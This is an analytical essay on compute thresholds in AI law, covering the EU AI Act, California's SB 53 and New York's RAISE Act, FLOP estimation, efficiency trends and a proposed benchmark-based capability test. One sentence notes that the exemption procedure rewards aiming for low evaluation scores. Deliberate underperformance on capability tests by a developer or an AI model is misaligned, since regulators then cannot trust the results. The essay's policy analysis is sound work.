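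A compute threshold also spares small developers, because computing is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they call optimistic. This protection weakens as chips improve. The computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about half as much after two years and less than $2 million after four.

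Compute therefore does fairly well on four of the five requirements for a legal definition. Its weakness is the fifth, the connection to harm.

For this reason, Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter. Developers of models above the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should determine which protective measures the developer has to take. Some precautions can apply from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

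Other laws also require closer scrutiny above a threshold, even though crossing it doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

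A compute threshold set too low makes developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary tests, while one set too high leaves some dangerous models unexamined. The second mistake is harder to correct, because only models above the threshold get the careful tests. A law that relies on compute therefore needs another way to cover models below the threshold.

### Working out the number

For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction, which is called the forward pass. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this costs two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore:

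C ≈ 6 × P × D

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Austria's regulator, RTR, gives the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article.

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters, 671 billion, but it is a mixture-of-experts model. It divides most of its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each token, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. The others do no work on that token, and the formula leaves them out. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

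6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6.0 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

It is easy to count total parameters instead of active ones, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define P as the total number of parameters. But they offer the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For neural networks in general, the guidelines multiply the number of passes during training by the number of operations in each pass, which depends on the active parameters.

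A developer can also start from the hardware. If it runs N chips for L seconds, and each chip can perform H operations per second but spends only a share U of that capacity on useful work, then:

C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission applies this method to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. It assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation, and gets about 10^23 FLOP, the level above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose. The unrounded result is 1.08 × 10^23, so the model would fall below that level if utilisation were under about 46%. Developers can measure their utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess it.

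The guidelines accept either method if the developer believes that the true amount is within 30% of its estimate. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves some doubt about whether the model is above the EU's threshold.

This matters more to a company close to the threshold than to the system as a whole. Heim and Koessler note that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and argue that the exact counting method is therefore not critical. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth.

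### The thresholds in law

The main rules set these thresholds:

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue condition | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
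| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the strictest duties | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | From 1 January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 also relies on training compute.

The American thresholds are ten times as high as the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but below the American ones, and so is GPT-4, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

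Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about their plans to train models above the compute threshold, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

California's SB 53 calls a model trained with more than 10^26 operations a "frontier model". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. All frontier developers have some duties, but the strictest apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 based its financial condition on the model's computing cost, which had to exceed $100 million. Lawmakers later replaced this with a revenue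 condition like California's.

The laws also differ in how their numbers can change. The executive order's figure was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, which the Secretary would then update regularly. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms or chips have improved. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative process.

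### The two levels of the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has basic duties to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines these models by their generality, or ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, but doesn't say how to measure it.

The European Commission therefore also uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Its guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality, but says it combines model size and amount of training data in one number. One of its reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but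 exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about 11 times as many tokens.

The criterion allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

The second level is for models with systemic risk. Their developers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model falls into this level if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. EU law therefore treats compute as evidence of capability, which other evidence can outweigh. In SB 53, compute is part of the definition, so a developer cannot avoid the classification by showing that its model is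 weak.

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the compute before the main training run and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold, so the notice may come before training. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must track the compute in case the model crosses it later. Developers that break the rules risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

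### What goes into the EU's total

Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that scaling laws describe that run and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Measuring every fine-tuned version would also be a burden. The argument that fine-tuning adds little compute was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

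The AI Act counts the cumulative compute instead. As a general rule, the European Commission includes everything that contributes to a model's capabilities. Developers must count:

- the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning;
- the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model) that isn't publicly accessible, including any samples they discard;
- the training of any existing models whose parameters they build into the new one.

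If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used to test the model, run failed experiments, generate synthetic data that anyone can access, and train separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

Developers can also leave out the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Suppose a company uses a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private training text. This requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token, for a total of 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the text takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, although training the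 larger model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The small model would even fall below 10^23, because for models without systemic risk the guidelines count only the compute that directly adjusts the parameters, here 4.8 × 10^22. New York's legislature was stricter. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost exceeded $5 million.

### Challenging the presumption

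A developer whose model crosses 10^25 can argue in its notification that the model should not count as having systemic risk. The simplest argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The developer must supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

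Under the guidelines, high-impact capabilities don't refer to a fixed level, so the standard changes as the field advances. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023, but its developer could now show that it is far behind the leaders. A threshold that has become too low is therefore less of a problem than it would be in a law that didn't let developers make this case.

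However, the procedure gives developers a reason to aim for low scores, so the Commission would need to repeat the tests with better elicitation before relying on the results.

Safety measures don't help a developer escape the classification. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

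### Models below the line

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk, however capable the model is. The EU therefore needs another way to cover capable models below the threshold. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

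Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission has to use its judgement.

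The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of the designation. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that passed 10^25 if the developer didn't notify the Commission. The duties then apply from the moment the model passed that threshold, and the Commission may fine the developer.

### Modified models

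Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model had systemic risk, the Act then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or further training on 5.2 trillion tokens. That is more than the EU's threshold for a whole new model. Many developers don't publish their compute. If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modifies a very large model of unknown compute can thus become a provider after about a quarter of the training it would take with Llama.

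The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. The original developer can't use the rule to split its own work into smaller models, because any training it does after the main run counts as part of the same model.

### Has the Commission changed the numbers?

The Commission had apparently not changed the 10^25 threshold by mid-November 2026. *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, by the compliance company Holistic AI, describes Article 51 as unchanged since its adoption. The company says it checked the text against the EU's official version. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, therefore did not change the threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the delay to the rules on high-risk systems as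 the Omnibus's most significant change.

The July 2025 guidelines also seem to be still in place. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gave the same figures (10^23, one third and 10^25) in April 2026. A law firm's update on Mondaq mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI published on 18 July 2026, but the firm probably got the year wrong, since the existing guidelines are dated 18 July 2025.

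The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold since at least 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

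Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends partly on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models should rise with the largest training runs. If their compute grows fourfold each year, a threshold of 10^25 in 2023 would correspond to about 6 × 10^26 three years later. If the threshold is meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger, Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach that level with less compute. They also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models just above the line are fairly harmless. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours a higher number.

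## How far has training compute come apart from capability?

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of the compute used to train a model. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. More compute allowed for a larger model and more text, which usually produced a more capable model. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that compute had been "steadily breaking down" as a proxy for capability. A fixed threshold now misses some very capable small models and catches more and more models that are far less capable than the best.

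### Better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, for example by removing duplicates from the training data or redesigning the network. If these improvements divide the compute needed for a given level of capability by r each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start takes 10^25 / r^t after t years.

Estimates of r include about 3, about 6 with wide uncertainty, and 16 to 60 for developers catching up with a level that someone else has already reached. Over three years, these rates lead to very different results:

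| Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years | Cost at $7 million per 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $260,000 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $32,000 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | $1,700 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | $32 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The lowest is based on how well models predict text, so it mostly reflects better pre-training. The middle one uses benchmark scores, which also improve with later stages of training. The highest ones compare the first model to reach a given level of capability with later models that matched it using less compute. Later developers can copy published methods and train on text written by the leading model. They can also optimize for the benchmarks, which makes catching up appear to take less compute than it does.

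The highest rates can't have lasted for three years, since nobody can train a model as good as GPT-4 for $32. DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on the lower rates. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and generally scores higher, but took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. That is a 6.4-fold reduction in compute, or about 2.9-fold a year. The true rate for this pair must be somewhat higher, because V3 is the better model. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained at the EU's threshold with one twenty-seventh of the compute.

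Small models provide more evidence of this trend. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, looked at models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Their best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years, though contamination may explain some of the rise. Hooker also notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is much smaller but still large, because Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much compute as Falcon (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP against 3.8 × 10^24).

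### Reasoning training

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compare GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at its "high" setting. GPT-4o scores 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scores 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores are 50% and 95%. The researchers think the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same amount on further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

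This comparison depends on some guesswork, because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or said how much compute the extra training took. The model also uses more computation on each answer, so the gain doesn't come from training alone.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence, because DeepSeek has said it started from DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero scored 10% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding that to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives about 4.0 × 10^24, which is still only about 40% of the EU's threshold.

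A legal compute total counts every operation equally. If a developer uses 10% more compute on a model, the total rises by the same amount whether the extra compute goes to pre-training or to reasoning, although the resulting models may be very different.

This particular problem could shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind report that this compute has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Even at tenfold every five months, it would grow from 10% of pre-training compute to more than 100% in about seven months. That growth can't continue for long, because companies would run out of chips. But the more compute developers put into reasoning, the more likely their models are to cross the legal thresholds.

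In the meantime, the shift could lead a regulator that ranks models by training compute to place a company's weaker model above its stronger one. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet GPT-5 is the more capable model, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

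However, Epoch AI's totals include only pre-training and post-training (later stages such as reasoning training). They leave out other computing that may have helped, such as generating synthetic data, so computing may have contributed more to GPT-5 than the comparison suggests.

### Compute spent on other models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, so it gets more information from each example than it would from the actual next token alone. An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Both models were tiny by today's standards, and the same savings may not apply to larger ones. But Meta also used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models, with the much larger Behemoth as their teacher.

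A complete count of compute would include training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its probabilities. Policies typically count only the student's training, according to researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. That leaves out the teacher's training, which largely determines what the student can learn.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating training text with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is reportedly a relatively extreme case. The EU counts this compute if the generated text isn't publicly accessible, while the revoked US order did not count it. This difference would rarely change a model's classification, because adding a quarter takes a model past 10^25 FLOP only if it was already above 8 × 10^24.

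Neither count includes the compute used to train GPT-4o itself. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 45 times as much. Adding all of that to phi-4's total would be unreasonable, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to sell to millions of customers. But leaving it out completely ignores much of the compute behind phi-4's abilities, and no share in between is obviously right.

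Reward models fall outside both counts too, although developers may generate millions of answers to train them. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The developers of Kimi K2 had models create entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking guides. A regulator could require companies to report all of this compute, but nobody knows how much each part adds to capability, or how the parts affect one another.

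### What happens after training

Even a complete count of training compute would leave out what a model can gain after training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets Claude use external tools and databases, which makes it much better at programming without any extra training. Some models also accept whole books in a prompt, and Hooker points out that a user could supply sensitive biological data this way even if the developer had kept it out of the training data.

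Users can also pay for more computation per answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that none of the EU's AI Act, the US order and the UK's emerging code of practice limits this inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts, which would put the second model well below the EU's threshold. These figures are illustrative. Experiments with higher token limits have found large gains on some tasks and almost none on others.

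Inference is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times. Lawmakers can't easily add inference compute to the training total, because a developer doesn't know before release how much compute its users will need.

### More and more models above the line

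The same thresholds also cover a growing number of ordinary models. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI's list had 33 such models. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

For many of these models, Epoch AI had to estimate compute from benchmark scores because the developers had published too little. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, and it didn't use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model's more efficient training would have made the estimate too high. Since these estimates are based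 on capability, the list is poor evidence that compute and capability are still correlated. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring developers to report their own figures.

The number of models above a fixed line can grow very quickly. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same pattern for higher thresholds. They assumed that the total computing used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Following the historical pattern, they gave about 90% of the training compute to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to allow for uncertainty in the assumptions. The table shows their median forecasts for the total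 number of models released, with 90% intervals in parentheses:

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Most of these models would be far from the frontier. In 2028, for example, the median forecast is that developers will release only 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest.

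Kumar and Manning's intervals contained all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they built their model with data from those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 depending on investment and the number of developers. This is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement doesn't prove much either.

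Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, which fits well with the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025, up from 24 at the end of 2024. Growth above 10^26 FLOP looked slower. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above that threshold, while the forecast for the end of the year was seven models. However, Epoch AI gave no estimate for several other leading models.

The list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether the 2026 forecasts are right. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the 32 that Kumar and Manning expected to be added that year. The supply of chips also seems to be keeping up with the forecast. Kumar and Manning's main source assumed that the stock of AI computing would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, and Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of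 newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes an annual report on AI, found that releases of notable models fell in every major region in 2025. The United States released 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Epoch AI had assumed in its median forecast that the number would grow by 18% a year. Some of the fall may disappear as researchers add late entries to the database.

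We can't tell from any of these counts exactly how many models the EU will regulate. Some models will never be available there, and companies that substantially modify an existing model may add to the total.

### Is a rough filter good enough?

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that fixed limits work for stable quantities such as birth weight, but that the relationship between compute and capability changes quickly. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict when a dangerous ability will appear. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made the same argument to policymakers. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them. Hooker led its research lab at the time.

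One of Hooker's complaints was that no released model met the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which risked making it "decorative". That stopped being true about seven months later, when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. The warning about small models still applies. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1 also took less than that.

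In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the most advanced language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute", so dangerous new abilities would probably appear first in the largest models. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, the largest model is no longer always the best, but a threshold doesn't need to identify the best model. Leading models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were all on Epoch AI's list in 2025, although it included the first two partly because they were so capable. A threshold of 10^25 therefore probably still covers the leading companies' main models, even though it can't rank them.

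Transformer also argued that governments can raise the threshold if testing finds no danger in the models just above it. Updating the number would also account for better pre-training methods, as Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's writers acknowledge, but not for distillation, reward models and tools. And no single threshold can both continue to cover models as capable as those of 2023 and rise with the largest training runs. If methods improve threefold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold, the first goal requires the threshold to fall by a factor of 27 over three years, while the second requires it to rise by a factor of 64, a gap of more than 1,700 times.

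Revision has also been slow. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the EU's threshold, but the Commission still doesn't seem to have changed it.

A threshold that adjusts automatically would avoid this delay. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make a regulator's workload easier to predict. But one enormous training run could raise the threshold enough to exempt everyone else. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month, would have fallen below that, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25.

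Hooker would instead examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of risk that includes more than compute. This would cover capable small models, but developers couldn't know before training whether their model would be included. The number of models examined would also depend on how many weak ones the regulator ranks. Adding 900 weak models to a ranking of 100 would increase the top 5% from five models to 50.

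The best argument for compute thresholds is that a first filter can be inexact. Transformer, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute only to decide which models to test. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, especially for start-ups, and most tests would find nothing. Later evidence supports this limited use of compute, and Ansari accepts thresholds as a useful first screen. But the EU's threshold does more than select models for testing, because the extra duties apply unless the developer wins an exemption. As the number of models grows, so does the burden of including harmless ones.

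A rough filter also does nothing about the dangerous models it misses. Transformer suggests extending the rules to models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, as versions of SB 1047, a failed California bill, would have done. It calls its own proposal "a bit of a fudge". A regulator applying such a rule would have to decide whether one model is as capable as another, the problem lawmakers had hoped to avoid by counting compute.

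## Could a law name a reference model and a fixed set of tests?

Hobbhahn and colleagues made the fullest attempt to define "as capable as model X" for legal use. Their method combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number and compares it with a reference model's. A model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. In their demonstration, DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st of 33 models because it kept running out of tokens.

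The Joint Research Centre released the proposal in October 2025 with five other external studies, to inform how the EU applies the AI Act. The proposal is not Commission policy. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, and they don't claim that their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. But Article 51 leaves room for a similar method, because it bases the evaluation of high-impact capabilities on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) quotes this passage in arguing that the Commission can regulate models below the compute threshold.

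### From four scores to one number

The regulator would first choose the benchmarks, perhaps with a group of experts. Each should be well known (with more than 100 citations, for example), publicly available and cheap to run, and should either test general ability or add something the others lack. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, HumanEval and, for agents, 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a shortened version of MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Their demonstration uses only the first four.

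The regulator then tests a wide range of models and rescales the scores so that no benchmark dominates the result just because its scores vary more. It then finds the first principal component of the scores, the same kind of weighted total that researchers use to look for a general factor. The reference model's total is the legal threshold.

For the 33 models in the demonstration, the formula is:

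Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA Diamond, M its score on the hardest level of MATH and H its score on HumanEval. The scores are fractions, so 73.5% is 0.735. A model that matches the table's average on every test gets zero. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' scores on it are closer together, so each point counts for more. After rescaling, the four tests have almost equal weights, between 23% and 26%.

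Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as their example of a reference model. Its result is:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The paper's table gives 0.993 because it uses unrounded multipliers. The paper sets the line at 0.99, so anyone who used the printed formula would find that GPT-4o fails the test it is supposed to define. A law would have to specify the number of decimal places. It would also have to name a dated version of the reference model, since the table lists only "gpt-4o" and OpenAI has offered several versions under that name.

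The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the table, but some of this variation comes from failed test runs. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview have implausibly low scores, and Llama-2-13b has exactly zero on three of the four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. These three models account for about 38% of the variation in the combined scores, so the scores partly reflect whether the tests ran properly rather than general capability.

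Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator rescales every benchmark from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights can come from the same statistical method, which makes them almost equal, or from the regulator's own judgement. They think this loses very little accuracy. It would probably suit a law better, because a company could check its result with simple arithmetic and the formula wouldn't change when someone else's score did.

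### Two cases from the table

These are the results for GPT-4o and three other models:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 | 63.8% |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 | 59.3% |

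Mistral Large misses GPT-4o's line by 0.051. Each additional correct answer on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, would add 3.27/198, or about 0.0165, so Mistral Large would need four more to cross the line. The standard error of its score on that test is about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions, so a difference of four questions could easily be due to chance. Averaging three runs, as the proposal requires, reduces only the part of this error that comes from randomness in the model's answers.

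The result also depends on the choice of tests. Mistral Large scores eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and lower on the other three tests. If the regulator dropped HumanEval and kept the other multipliers, Mistral Large would lead by about 0.02. It would also lead on a plain average of the remaining three tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval no longer separated the best models, so a regulator could easily have left it out.

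DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are a much clearer case. V3 is well above the line and Llama is well below it, but Llama's training compute is above the EU's threshold and V3's is far below. V3 scores higher than Llama on all four tests, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. GPT-4o also scores higher than Llama on all four, though by only 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro. If these scores are roughly right, the compute threshold puts extra duties on the weaker model but not the stronger one, and a test against GPT-4o would do the opposite.

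The proposal therefore works well for models that score far above or below the reference model. Companies whose models score close to it would have good reason to dispute the result, and the regulator would struggle to prove that the result was right.

### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by adding random errors to the scores, removing benchmarks and removing models. They measured how much the ranking changed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is completely reversed. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so we can convert tau into the number of pairs that changed places:

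| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Random errors of 10 points | 0.82 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

(For the 10-point errors, the study prints both 0.72 and 0.82, but only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of pairs.)

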